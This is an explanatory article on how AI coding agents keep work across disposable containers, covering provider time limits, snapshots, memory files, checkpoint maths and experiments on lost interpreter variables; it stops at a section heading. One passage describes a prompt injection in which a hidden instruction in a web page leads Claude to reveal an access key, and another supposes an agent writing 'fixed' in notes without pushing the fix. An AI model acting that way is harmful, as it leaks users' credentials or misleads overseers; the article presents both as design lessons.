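By default, a Docker snapshot saves only the disk, so a new container has the old one's files and packages but starts with no programs running. With an extra option, Docker also saves memory, and the new container continues from the old one's state, though it takes longer to load. Every new container also gets any sensitive data left on the saved disk, so Docker tells developers to remove credentials before saving it.

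OpenAI's Agents API has reusable templates, but OpenAI says they "save configuration, not a running workspace". A new session started from a template installs the listed packages and runs the setup commands again, but it has none of the files an agent made in an earlier session. It may also get newer package versions unless the developer has specified exact ones.

### Three kinds of saved state in OpenAI's SDK

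OpenAI also offers the Agents SDK, a code library for developers who run the harness themselves. Their sandboxes can run on their own computers or with an outside provider. Since the harness and the sandbox may be in different places, OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates three kinds of saved state:

- `RunState` holds the harness's side of the work: messages to and from the model, the state of its tools, approvals, and which agent is active.
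- Session state is a stored description of a sandbox session, which the developer's software can use to reconnect to it.
- A snapshot holds saved workspace contents for starting a new sandbox session.

When a run begins, the SDK looks for a workspace in a fixed order:

1. If the developer passes in a sandbox session that is still live, the run uses it.
2. Otherwise, if the run is resuming from a `RunState`, it uses the session state stored there.
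3. Otherwise, if the developer supplies session state directly, it uses that.
4. Otherwise, it creates a new session. Only here do a snapshot or a manifest, which is a list of the files and settings a new workspace should start with, have any effect.

This order can surprise a developer who supplies both a live session and yesterday's snapshot, hoping to restore yesterday's files. The run uses the live session as it is and ignores the snapshot. To restore the files, the developer has to start a new session.

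In OpenAI's example of resuming work, an agent builds the first version of an app, and the program saves the conversation history and the session state separately before closing the session. Later, the program reconnects to the sandbox and sends the old history with a new message asking the agent to continue from the existing workspace and write tests. The conversation and the workspace need separate treatment because the history records what the model did, while the restored workspace contains the code the tests run against. Snapshots do not include folders mounted from outside storage.

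### Limits in 2026

Not every provider has moved to longer-lived workspaces. In March 2026, Microsoft's code interpreter for agents on its Foundry platform still ended a session after an hour by default, or after 30 minutes without use. The table lists the limits in each company's documentation on the date shown.

| Product and date | When idle | Longest life | What comes back afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
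| Anthropic code execution, November 2026 | Checkpoint after about 5 minutes | 30 days from creation | Files; variables with programmatic tool calling |
| OpenAI code interpreter, November 2026 | Expires after 20 minutes | None stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI hosted shell, 2026 | Expires after 20 minutes in OpenAI's example | None stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI Agents API sandbox, October 2026 | Keep-alives; possible deletion an hour after they and all activity stop | None stated | Nothing from the sandbox itself |
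| Google managed agents, October 2026 | Saved and stopped after 15 minutes | 7 days from last use | Files, packages and repositories |
| Microsoft Foundry code interpreter, March 2026 | Expires after 30 minutes | 1 hour by default | None stated |
| Docker cloud sandboxes, November 2026 | No separate idle limit | 1 hour by default; extensions up to 24 hours from creation | Memory and files, if the sandbox can be stopped |
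| Cloudflare Sandboxes, April 2026 | Sleeps after a period the developer can set | None stated | Backed-up folders; whole disk once snapshots arrive |
| OpenRouter shell tool, September 2026 | Sleeps after 5 minutes | None stated | Saved files, under the same ID |

How quickly a container shuts down is a poor guide to how long the work in it lasts. Among the three large AI companies, Anthropic's containers go idle fastest, but their files remain available longer than files in idle containers at OpenAI or Google.

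These limits can also change at short notice. In August 2026, OpenRouter's containers slept after 15 minutes by default, and developers could raise this to four hours. By September the limit was five minutes for everyone. OpenRouter still accepts the old setting but ignores it, so an application that sets four hours gets five minutes and no error message.

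## How does work outlive a container that is thrown away?

An application can ignore most of these time limits if it keeps nothing irreplaceable in the container. The files are stored elsewhere, each new container fetches them when it starts, and the application or the agent copies changed files out before the container ends. Losing the container then means taking the time to build another one and losing any work the model did since the last copy.

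### Uploaded files and published outputs

An application can use a stored file's ID to attach the file to each new container, so the user in the sales example would not have had to upload it twice. OpenAI's Agents API accepts such IDs when an application creates a session. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for long-running agents, works similarly. An example in Anthropic's *Resources* pairs a file's ID with `/uploads/receipt.pdf`, the path where the file will appear in the container.

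In the Agents API, OpenAI copies everything under `/workspace/outputs` out of the sandbox when a turn completes. Nobody can change the copies afterward, and the application can download them even after the sandbox has expired. In OpenAI's example, the agent reads a spreadsheet containing 10, 20 and 30 and writes the total, 60, to a file in that folder, which the application then downloads. If a run stops in the middle of a turn, OpenAI has probably copied nothing from that turn. OpenAI cautions that a turn can complete even though one of its tools failed, so the application should check that the file it expects is there.

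Deleting a Managed Agents session deletes its output files. Memory stores and saved environment settings remain, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. An output written at the very end can take a few seconds to appear in the session's file list, so a program that deletes each session as soon as it goes idle could delete that output before retrieving it.

### Repositories and mounted storage

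Programmers already keep code outside any one machine, usually in a Git repository, which is a project folder with a record of every saved change. An agent clones (copies) the repository into the container. It saves its changes as commits on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged, and pushes the branch to a server such as GitHub. It can then open a pull request to ask the project's owners to review and merge the changes. Any commits the agent hasn't pushed are lost when the container is thrown away.

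Repositories suit code better than large collections of documents. For document collections, OpenAI's Agents SDK can mount storage from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare or Box as a folder, so the agent can open one contract out of thousands without copying the rest. Snapshots leave out mounted folders, so a new container's manifest must list the mount again. Developers can't add or change a mount while a sandbox is running.

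### Memory folders

A memory folder holds notes that an agent leaves for later runs. The OpenAI SDK can write these notes automatically. When a sandbox session closes, the SDK summarises the conversations, extracts possible lessons and merges them into `MEMORY.md` and a shorter file, `memory_summary.md`. At the start of the next run, it adds `memory_summary.md` to the model's context. The agent searches `MEMORY.md` if earlier work looks relevant, and opens the summary of a particular run only when it needs more detail.

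By default this folder sits in the workspace, so the notes expire along with everything else. To keep them, the developer has to reuse the session, start from a snapshot or put the folder on mounted storage.

Anthropic makes the memory store a separate object, which appears in the container as a folder under `/mnt/memory`. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents share, such as a read-only company-wide store and a store for each user that agents can also change. A log records which agent and session each memory came from.

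Developers who run Anthropic's harness on their own machines have to arrange more of this themselves. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* says that the software keeps conversation transcripts, memory files and working files on the container's disk by default. A session store copies the transcripts elsewhere, but not the memory or working files. If a batch of the transcript fails to reach the store, the software drops it, sends a `mirror_error` message and lets the agent continue. A developer who isn't watching for that message could later resume a conversation with part of it missing.

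### One bug fix in two containers

In this invented example, an online shop sometimes charges customers a penny too much. Work on the problem takes place in two containers, a day apart. They share only the shop's repository, which includes a notes file, `NOTES.md`. Each container runs the same set-up script to install the packages the shop's code needs.

On Monday:

1. The first container starts, runs the recipe and clones the repository. The agent creates a branch called `fix-rounding`.
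2. The agent starts a test database, loads 500 sample orders and runs the shop's 80 tests. One fails. The agent saves a detailed trace of the failure in `debug.log`.
3. It tries storing prices with more decimal places, but the payment code rejects them, so it undoes the change.
4. It then finds that `cart.py` rounds the tax on every item instead of on the total, and corrects this. The failing test passes. A test for invoices now fails, because `invoice.py` rounds in the old way.
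5. In `NOTES.md` it writes down the cause, the finished change, the remaining change to `invoice.py`, the command that runs the tests, and a warning not to add decimal places.
6. It commits `cart.py` and the notes, and pushes the branch. The container expires overnight.

On Tuesday:

7. A second container starts, runs the recipe and clones `fix-rounding`. The agent has no record of Monday's conversation.
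8. It reads the notes, starts a new database, reloads the sample orders and runs the tests. Only the invoice test fails, which matches the notes.
9. It corrects `invoice.py`, and all 80 tests pass. It deletes the notes file, pushes the branch and opens a pull request.

The database and `debug.log` disappeared with the first container, but the second agent could recreate the database and didn't need the log. The warning about decimal places would have been harder to replace. The code on the branch shows what the first agent changed but not the idea it abandoned, so without the note the second agent might have tried that idea again. The second agent was also right to run the tests first, because the first agent could have written "fixed" in its notes and then failed to push the fix.

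### How Codex and Claude Code fetch code and cache set-up

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents that work in roughly this way. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the cloud version of Codex clones the repository and checks out the branch it will work on, so the user has to push local code to GitHub first. The work comes back as pull requests.

OpenAI divides each cloud task into a set-up phase and an agent phase. The container has internet access during set-up, when it can install packages, but is offline during the agent phase unless the user allows access. By default, the recipe therefore has to install everything the agent will need. User-supplied passwords and keys are available during set-up, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

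Running a long set-up script for every task would be slow, so Codex saves the container's state after set-up. The details here come from an independent guide, *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), which gives a limit of 12 hours from the end of the set-up script. If a new task starts within that time, Codex restores the saved state, checks out the right branch and runs a shorter maintenance script, for example to update packages. Otherwise it clones the repository and runs the whole set-up again. If the limit does run from the end of set-up, a project in constant use still needs about two full rebuilds a day.

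Rebuilding the environment can take longer than the work itself. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer described a project whose set-up often took 13 minutes or more, including 5 to 10 minutes preparing a file for a code-checking tool. After OpenAI introduced caching, the developer's tasks still took 15 minutes to change a few lines. This is one user's account of an unusually heavy project, although another user replied with similar problems.

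Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its web version gives each session a new virtual machine with the repository already cloned. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* sets out the caching:

1. The first session in an environment runs the user's set-up script. The script should finish within about five minutes, and if it reports an error the session doesn't start.
2. Anthropic then takes a snapshot of the disk.
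3. Later sessions start from that snapshot and skip the script.
4. After about seven days, or sooner if the user changes the script or the list of permitted websites, Anthropic runs the script again and takes a new snapshot.

The snapshot holds only files. A database that the script installed will be there in the next session, but Claude has to start it again. Packages that Claude installs during a session aren't available in other sessions, so a user who wants a package every time has to add it to the script.

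Claude pushes its changes through a proxy, a go-between server that holds the user's real GitHub credentials outside the machine. The proxy allows pushes only to the session's current branch.

Anthropic reclaims a session's machine after the session has been idle for some time. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a user who reopens the session gets a new machine with the conversation restored, but commands that were still running are gone. Anthropic doesn't say there whether Claude's unpushed edits are restored, so it is safer to assume that they aren't.

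The session also contains only what reached it through the repository or the environment's settings, so it doesn't include personal instructions stored on the user's laptop. If a project isn't on GitHub, Claude Code can instead upload the whole repository with its history, up to 100 MB, but not files the user never added to Git.

For complex tasks, Anthropic suggests making a plan locally, saving it in the repository as a file such as `docs/migration-plan.md`, and pushing it so that a cloud session can carry it out. The plan serves the same purpose as `NOTES.md` in the example, except that a person has checked it first.

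| | Codex cloud | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|
| How code gets in | Clone from GitHub | Clone from GitHub, or an uploaded copy |
| Internet during the agent's work | Off by default | Package sites and other approved domains by default |
| Life of the saved set-up | Up to 12 hours after set-up ends | About 7 days |
| When a task reuses it | Checks out the branch, runs a maintenance script | Starts from the saved disk, skips the set-up script |
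| How work gets out | Pull request | Push to the session's branch |

Other companies have adopted parts of the same arrangement. The French AI company Mistral deletes a coding sandbox when its session stops, times out or fails, and Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* tells users to inspect the branch, commits or pull request instead. *Cloud Environment Setup*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes preparing repositories and packages in the background so that they are ready when an agent starts.

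### How Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents

Pushing a branch saves the code, but a long run also depends on the conversation and on the harness that calls the model. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its first design for Managed Agents put all three at risk at once.

The single container that held the sandbox, the harness and the session log was easy to build, because the harness could edit files directly and engineers had no connections between services to design. But each container became what engineers call a pet, a machine that someone has to nurse because nothing can replace it. (They call interchangeable machines cattle.)

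A container that stopped responding was nearly as bad as one that failed and lost the session. Engineers could see only its event stream, where a bug in the harness, a dropped network message and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data, so in practice the engineers couldn't debug it. The harness also needed the files to be in its own container, so customers who wanted Claude to work inside a private company network had to link that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

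Anthropic separated the three parts. The log now sits in its own storage, the harness runs outside the container, and the harness treats the container as one more tool. A container failure goes like this:

1. Claude asks to run a command, and the harness passes it to the container.
2. The container dies before it returns anything.
3. The harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call, much as it would report a command that ended in an error.
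4. If Claude decides to try again, the service can create a new container from a standard recipe that lists the resources it needs.
5. Claude carries on with the same conversation.

The harness can also be replaced. It writes each event to the log as it goes, so if it crashes, a new one can load the log using the session's ID and continue from the last event.

Step 4 brings back the resources in the recipe, such as a cloned repository. Anthropic's account does not describe recovering files that Claude had written in the dead container but not yet sent elsewhere. In the bug-fix example, a crash between steps 4 and 6 on Monday could still have erased the change to `cart.py`. Claude could have made the edit again using the error message and its earlier reasoning, which would still have been in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service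 now also checkpoints a container when its session goes idle. This protects files during a pause, but not necessarily during a crash.

The split also let Anthropic move credentials away from the code that Claude writes. In the single container, an attacker who hid a malicious instruction in a web page or document only had to get Claude to read its own settings and reveal an access key. Now the service uses a repository's key to set up the clone, and Claude can push and pull without handling the key. A proxy fetches keys for other services from a separate vault. OpenAI recommends the same split to users of its SDK, and describes running the harness inside the sandbox as a convenience for prototypes.

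Anthropic reported that the median time a session waits before the model's first word fell by roughly 60%. The 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and clone the repository, even if Claude never ran any code. Now Claude can begin as soon as the harness has read the log.

Anthropic did not publish the waiting times, so a 60% drop could mean a fall from ten seconds to four or from one second to 0.4. A session that needs a container may only postpone that wait until its first command. These figures measure speed and don't show whether agents finished more tasks or recovered from more failures.

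### Durable computers or replaceable containers?

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, had argued for the opposite approach a few months earlier. Its January 2026 post *Code And Let Live*, which the software developer Simon Willison attributes to Kurt Mackey, declared that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete" and introduced Sprites. These are Linux machines that start in a second or two, have 100 GB of persistent storage, sleep when idle and last until their owner deletes them.

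Mackey accepts disposable machines for running finished software, where they make it easy to add capacity and limit the damage from a failure, but objects to using them for agents. A human programmer doesn't build a new computer for each change, and in Mackey's view an agent shouldn't have to either. People end up building databases and cloud storage around the sandbox only because they can't trust a file to stay there. Mackey regards plan files as another symptom, since many are really lists of stored values written as prose. By that standard, `NOTES.md` in the bug-fix example is a workaround.

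Mackey thinks time limits matter less often, and guesses that 99% of agent runs need less than 15 minutes. But some tasks consist mostly of waiting for other systems. Mackey had an agent write documentation for Sprites by building and testing examples one at a time, and expects that some services respond slowly enough for such a job to outlast a sandbox. On a machine that stays up, an agent can also see what happens after the code is written. In one Fly.io product, the agent sees the logs of the application it built and starts investigating when a user triggers an error.

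Anthropic's experience with its first design offers the best answer. If everything valuable is on one machine, it is all lost when that machine fails, and durable storage doesn't help if the storage fails too. Fly.io knew this problem from its older product. It acknowledges in *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, a follow-up post by a colleague of Mackey's, that disks attached to a physical server can lose data when the server fails. Such disks also tie a customer's machine to that server, and Fly.io needed three years to make moving them work properly.

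Sprites get around the objection by keeping the lasting copy of their files in object storage, the kind of replicated cloud storage that also holds photos and backups. The local disk is only a fast temporary copy. "The durable state of a Sprite is simply a URL," according to the follow-up post, so if the hardware fails, another server can take over from that address. The agent sees one persistent computer, though the physical machine underneath is as replaceable as Anthropic's containers. A Sprite can also be restored to a saved state to undo an agent's mistakes. In Mackey's example, a machine wrecked by a bad command was restored in about a second, with its packages still installed.

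This reply works for files but doesn't address Anthropic's point about credentials. Fly.io installs Claude and Codex on the Sprite, and Willison describes Claude signing in to the user's existing account there, so the harness runs on the same machine as the code it writes. A durable disk also doesn't restart a crashed harness or identify the last step it took. Users could pair a Sprite with a harness and log outside it, but Fly.io's posts describe running the agent inside.

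Since then the two positions have moved closer. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes "persistent filesystems" and calls the service stateful by design. The positions still differ on how much useful state lies outside the repository, the log and the recipe. A bug fix in a well-kept repository leaves very little state outside them. Mackey's other example is an application for managing the family's devices, which had run on a Sprite for a month with no separate finished version. In that case the machine is the product, and rebuilding it from a recipe would be pointless. The follow-up post expresses less certainty than Mackey does that most software will go this way, and still favors moving a finished application to ordinary containers before offering it to many users.

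Cost alone doesn't settle whether to keep a container or rebuild it. Anthropic estimates that a small container costs about $0.05 an hour, while one long agent session can use several dollars' worth of model text. Keeping the container is cheap, but so is rebuilding it with a script, which makes no model calls. Rebuilding gets expensive when the model has to work out again what it already learned. Neither company published a comparison of how many tasks agents complete under each design, and Mackey openly says he is selling something in the post.

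### How often to save

Whichever design a developer chooses, work since the last save is at risk, and saving takes time. Operators of long computations faced the same choice decades ago. Young (1974), in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, gave a rule that engineers still use:

interval ≈ √(2 × *C* × *M*)

Here *C* is the time one save takes and *M* is the average time between losses. The rule balances two kinds of waste. If the agent saves after every *T* seconds of work, saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the working time. A loss can come at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval, *T*/2. Losses come once every *M* seconds on average, which makes the second fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total is

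waste ≈ *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's interval.

Suppose a save takes 10 seconds and the agent loses its container every four hours (14,400 seconds) on average. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 14,400), or about 537 seconds (nine minutes). The agent then wastes about 3.7% of its time, half on saving and half on redoing lost work.

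| Save every | Time spent saving | Time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16.7% | 0.2% | 16.9% |
| 5 minutes | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 9 minutes | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 20 minutes | 0.8% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

A developer doesn't need to save exactly every nine minutes, because any interval from five to 20 minutes wastes 5% or less. An agent can therefore wait for a sensible stopping point, such as a passing test, instead of saving a half-edited file. Speeding up the save reduces waste more than fine-tuning the interval does. With a one-second save, the best interval falls to just under three minutes and the waste to about 1.2%.

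Rebuilding the container after each loss also takes time, however often the agent saves. For the Codex user with the 13-minute set-up, a loss every four hours would add another 5.4%, more than saving and redoing work combined. That user would gain more from a better set-up cache than from a better saving schedule.

Young's rule assumes that losses come at random. Some of the early failures in OpenAI's containers looked random, including the one reported three minutes into a call, but developers know a published expiry time in advance. If a container has a fixed lifetime of eight hours and never fails earlier, one 10-second save shortly before the end is enough, and it takes about 0.03% of the time. With an idle timeout, the container expires only after work has stopped, so the agent should save at the end of every turn in case the user doesn't come back. Containers can also fail without warning,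 so the agent still needs to save during long turns, and Young's interval is a reasonable guide to how often.

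## What does a reset cost an agent in experiments?

Young's rule assumes that an agent redoes lost work and then continues, but in experiments some agents repeat the lost work until they run out of turns. In one study, however, a reset seemed to help agents whose earlier work had gone wrong.

The two most detailed studies reset only interpreter state, during a task. There is less evidence on container expiry, and it comes mainly from an experiment that crashed sandboxes partway through a task.

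### Training with variables, then losing them

May and colleagues asked whether an agent that has learned to rely on variables can still work when they vanish after every turn. In their main task, Opaque Knapsack, the agent has to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items from a list of 40 to 65. It learns an item's weight, value and class only by inspecting it with a tool call. Only four of the 26 possible classes are allowed. The agent finds out which ones by trying to take items, and it can't put an item back after taking it. The score is the value of the chosen items divided by the best possible value.

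The agent therefore needs a table of the items it has inspected. If variables persist, the table can stay in one. If they reset, the agent has to print the table and copy it into its next program, or inspect the items again. The experiment went as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, solved each training puzzle twice, once with variables that persisted between turns and once with resets.
2. The researchers kept 1,000 puzzles for which both solutions passed their quality checks.
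3. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the solutions with kept variables, and another copy on the solutions with resets.
4. They tested each copy under both arrangements on the same 25 new puzzles, with at most 40 turns per puzzle. A turn here is one attempted call to the model, so a failed call also uses one up.
5. They ran every test with a limit of 80 tool calls per turn, and again with a limit of 25.

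The table shows average scores and the average number of tokens per puzzle. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models process text.

| Variables in training | Variables in testing | Score, 80 calls | Tokens | Score, 25 calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.77 | 37,000 | 0.66 | 113,000 |
| Kept | Reset | 0.61 | 162,000 | 0.07 | 498,000 |
| Reset | Kept | 0.23 | 128,000 | 0.12 | 288,000 |
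| Reset | Reset | 0.51 | 146,000 | 0.26 | 172,000 |

With 80 calls per turn, the agent trained with persistent variables scored 0.77 with them and 0.61 without them. The 95% interval for this gap runs from 0.00 to 0.32, so the loss of quality is uncertain. The increase in token use is clearer, as the agent used 4.4 times as many tokens without persistent variables. With 25 calls per turn, the token ratio was about the same, but the score fell from 0.66 with persistent variables to 0.07 without them.

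This agent's instructions included a warning that state resets after each turn, with examples of printing data and rebuilding it. It mostly kept working as it had in training, though, and at the 25-call limit it hit a missing-variable error in about five turns per puzzle.

The results for the agent trained with resets are harder to interpret. It scored 0.51 when tested with resets, compared with 0.77 for the agent trained and tested with persistent variables. Resets may account for some of that difference, but the training material also differed. Training solutions written with resets were about 2.3 times as long, and 117 of the 1,000 showed signs of having been cut to fit. The agent's score dropped to 0.23 when variables persisted, so persistence didn't help an agent that hadn't learned to use it.

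### A 61-call inspection

In May and colleagues' example of the collapse, inspecting the whole item list takes 61 tool calls, which fits into one turn with a limit of 80. An agent whose variables reset may have to repeat the inspection whenever it needs the table. This uses more tokens, but each run finishes.

With a limit of 25, the system stops the code before the 26th call. An agent that keeps its variables can continue from there, while an agent that starts again never gets past the same point:

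| Turn | Variables kept | Variables reset, agent starts again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls 1–25 | Calls 1–25 |
| 2 | Calls 26–50 | Calls 1–25 |
| 3 | Calls 51–61, finished | Calls 1–25 |
| 40 | Not needed | Calls 1–25 |

By turn 40, the second agent would have made 1,000 calls, more than 16 times as many as the inspection needs, and its table would still be incomplete.

In the recorded runs at the 25-call limit, the agent that had lost its variables made an average of 681 inspection calls per puzzle but saw only 25.7 different items, so 96% of its inspections were repeats. It ran out of turns in 23 of the 25 puzzles. When the same agent kept its variables, it saw 36.8 different items in 89 calls.

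The agent failed mainly because repeated inspections used up the calls it needed for taking items, rather than because it had too little information. May and colleagues calculated that the best selection from the items it had seen would have scored 0.71, but it achieved only 9% of that value.

The agent could have avoided the loop by printing each record and starting the next turn with the next item, because anything the code printed before the system stopped it stayed in the conversation. More turns didn't help an agent that never tried this. On a set of 20 puzzles it scored 0.08 with 40 turns and 0.09 with 160, although most of the longer runs hit a time limit before using all their turns.

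The result also held when the researchers ran the same agents a second time and when they repeated the training with two other small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, lowering the limit from 80 calls to 25 widened the gap between kept and reset variables by 0.40 to 0.55.

### Tasks that stayed under the limit

Two control tasks show when the call limit matters. In Navigation, the agent looks for a route through a network of locations with hidden traps, keys and a locked gate. In Rule Diagnosis, it tests about 30 numbers to work out a hidden mathematical rule. Each task had its own pair of trained agents and 16 test cases. The table covers the agents trained with kept variables, and its gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

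| Task | Calls per turn | Variables kept | Variables reset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Knapsack | 80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| | 25 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Navigation | 80 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| | 25 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Rule Diagnosis | 80 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| | 25 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Tightening the limit narrowed the gap in Navigation and widened it slightly in Rule Diagnosis, but with so few test cases both changes could be due to chance. Neither task showed a collapse like the one in the packing puzzle. The agents' programs for these two tasks were shorter, averaging 5.2 calls in Navigation and never exceeding 19 in Rule Diagnosis, so the 25-call limit rarely or never interrupted them.

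Resets still hurt the agent in Rule Diagnosis, where it lost roughly 0.3 to 0.4 at both limits without reaching either one. So although an interrupted loop explains the near-total failure on the packing puzzle, losing variables can also lower the quality of an agent's work in other ways.

The researchers then changed Navigation so that the agent could look up only two locations per call instead of 50. Its programs grew to 21.4 calls on average, and the 25-call limit constantly interrupted them. Scores fell from 0.48 to 0.17 with kept variables and from 0.44 to 0.04 with resets. After 98% of the interruptions, the agent with kept variables started its map over, although the old one was still in memory.

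### Giving the variables back

May and colleagues tested whether missing variables were the whole problem by letting them survive into the next turn when the 25-call limit cut a program short on the packing puzzle. Variables still reset after an ordinary turn.

The missing-variable errors on those turns disappeared, but the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a new run that kept variables throughout. The increase closed 17% of the gap, with an interval from 1% to 36%. The agent restarted its inspection as often as before.

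In a further test, the system also listed the variables that had survived. The agent then started again after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score stayed at 0.08. The instructions still described a runtime that resets, which conflicted with the list. The agent also had no record of where the interrupted loop had stopped. May and colleagues did not test a program that saves its position as it runs. In a container whose files outlast each call, an agent could do this by writing every record to disk.

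These were small models with specialised training on artificial puzzles, so the exact scores probably won't carry over to commercial systems, but the combination that caused the collapse may. Anthropic's 90-second limit on a cell also cuts programs short, but the variables normally persist, so a model can resume if it knows how far it got.

### Persistent variables in larger models

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial and open models, without special training, on 240 tasks that resemble office and household errands, such as scheduling a meeting or spending gift cards across several grocery stores. The tasks run on simulated versions of services like Uber and Venmo, and a typical task in the main set takes about 50 calls to these services. A program checks each final answer and, where relevant, the resulting bookings or payments.

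The researchers compared three ways for a model to call tools. In ordinary tool calling, the model makes one call at a time and reads each result. In programmatic tool calling, it writes code that makes the calls, but each piece of code starts in a fresh environment. Their own system, I-PTC, runs the code in a persistent Python process. I-PTC also has two features unrelated to persistence. The model can look up a tool's description when it needs it, and the system adds corrections to those descriptions after errors.

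| Model | One call at a time | Code, fresh each time | I-PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1% | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.9% | 37.3% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.8% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% |
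| Qwen 3.5-397B | 43.5% | 75.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28.1% | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Letting the model write code made a far bigger difference than adding I-PTC. For GPT-5.4, fresh code raised the pass rate by 53 points, and I-PTC added another 8.5. The two Claude models did slightly worse with I-PTC, though for Opus 4.7 the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. Qwen 3.5-397B lost more than either Claude model, although Mao and colleagues call Claude the main exception.

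Persistence had its clearest effect on follow-up questions. Seventy of the tasks have two turns, where each user message counts as one turn however much code the model runs to answer it. In one example, the user asks when four people are all free to meet, then asks which extra times open up now that one of them can't come. If the calendars are still in a variable, the model hardly needs to fetch anything for the second question.

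| Model | Service calls for the follow-up, fresh code | With I-PTC | Correct follow-ups, fresh code | With I-PTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6 | 8.0 | 78.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26.9 | 4.1 | 69.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.8 | 8.1 | 77.1% | 78.6% |

Without resets, Flash-Lite saved as many calls as GPT-5.4, but its accuracy barely improved. After a reset, it could fetch the calendars again and usually reach the same answer, so the reset mostly added calls. The simulated services return the same data each time and charge nothing, so repeating a call is less of a burden than it would be with a slow or paid service.

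In another 70 tasks, a service fails once and works on the next attempt, and the instructions don't mention the failure. All three models had recovery rates 7 to 12 points higher with I-PTC. If a program fails partway through in the persistent process, everything it computed before the error is still there.

### How much of this is persistence?

I-PTC's total gain includes the effects of its other two features, so Mao and colleagues also switched them on and off separately for two models, with and without persistent variables.

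| Other features | GPT-5.4 mini, reset | Kept | Flash-Lite, reset | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 61.3% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Look-up | 65.8% | 68.1% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Corrections | 57.2% | 62.9% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Both | 64.7% | 68.0% | 70.7% | 72.8% |

Keeping variables helped in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points and 2.8 on average. Several of these gains are no bigger than the variation between runs, but eight gains out of eight would be unlikely if persistence did nothing. For GPT-5.4 mini, looking up tool descriptions added 6.7 points even when variables were reset, about three times what persistence alone added. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis for GPT-5.4, so it is unknown how much of its 8.5-point rise came from persistence.

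A test of eight Qwen 3.5 models, from very small to very large, also compares keeping variables with resetting them, without the other features. The effect of keeping them ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.3. The largest model gained 2.5 points, which suggests that the added features, not the kept variables, caused its poor result with the full system.

Persistence alone also didn't reduce token use. Without the other two features, GPT-5.4 mini used about 129,000 tokens per task with kept variables and 72,000 with resets, counting repeated text each time the model read it. Most of I-PTC's token savings came from the look-up feature. Keeping variables did reduce calls to outside services, by 19% to 40% across three models.

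The models used the state they kept. When the researchers reran each piece of GPT-5.4's code in an empty environment, 61% failed because something from earlier was missing. This figure includes missing imports, which a model can restore with one line, so it overstates how often the code depended on state that was hard to replace.

### The providers' own tools

Mao and colleagues also ran the tasks with code tools from the model providers. For GPT models they used an experimental Codex mode that starts each program in a fresh sandbox. Google had no equivalent in July 2026, so the researchers built one on top of its command-line program that also kept nothing between programs. For Claude they used Anthropic's built-in code execution tool.

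| Model | Provider's tool | I-PTC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 80.6% |

The results are weak evidence about the effect of persistence because the setups differed in too many other ways. For example, the GPT models could reason at length in Codex but not in the I-PTC runs. The GPT and Gemini figures for the providers' tools also come from single runs. The providers' tools used 2.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens, but the researchers attribute this to the surrounding software, which in Codex's case resends its own instructions on every model call.

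Code in OpenAI's code interpreter and Google's code execution tool can't call outside services, so the model has to make each call itself and copy the results into its code. In separate tests of these tools, GPT-5.4 passed 17.6% of the tasks, about the same as with no code tool, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than without one. For tasks like these, a hosted workspace that can't reach the data is of little use, even if it persists.

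### When old state does harm

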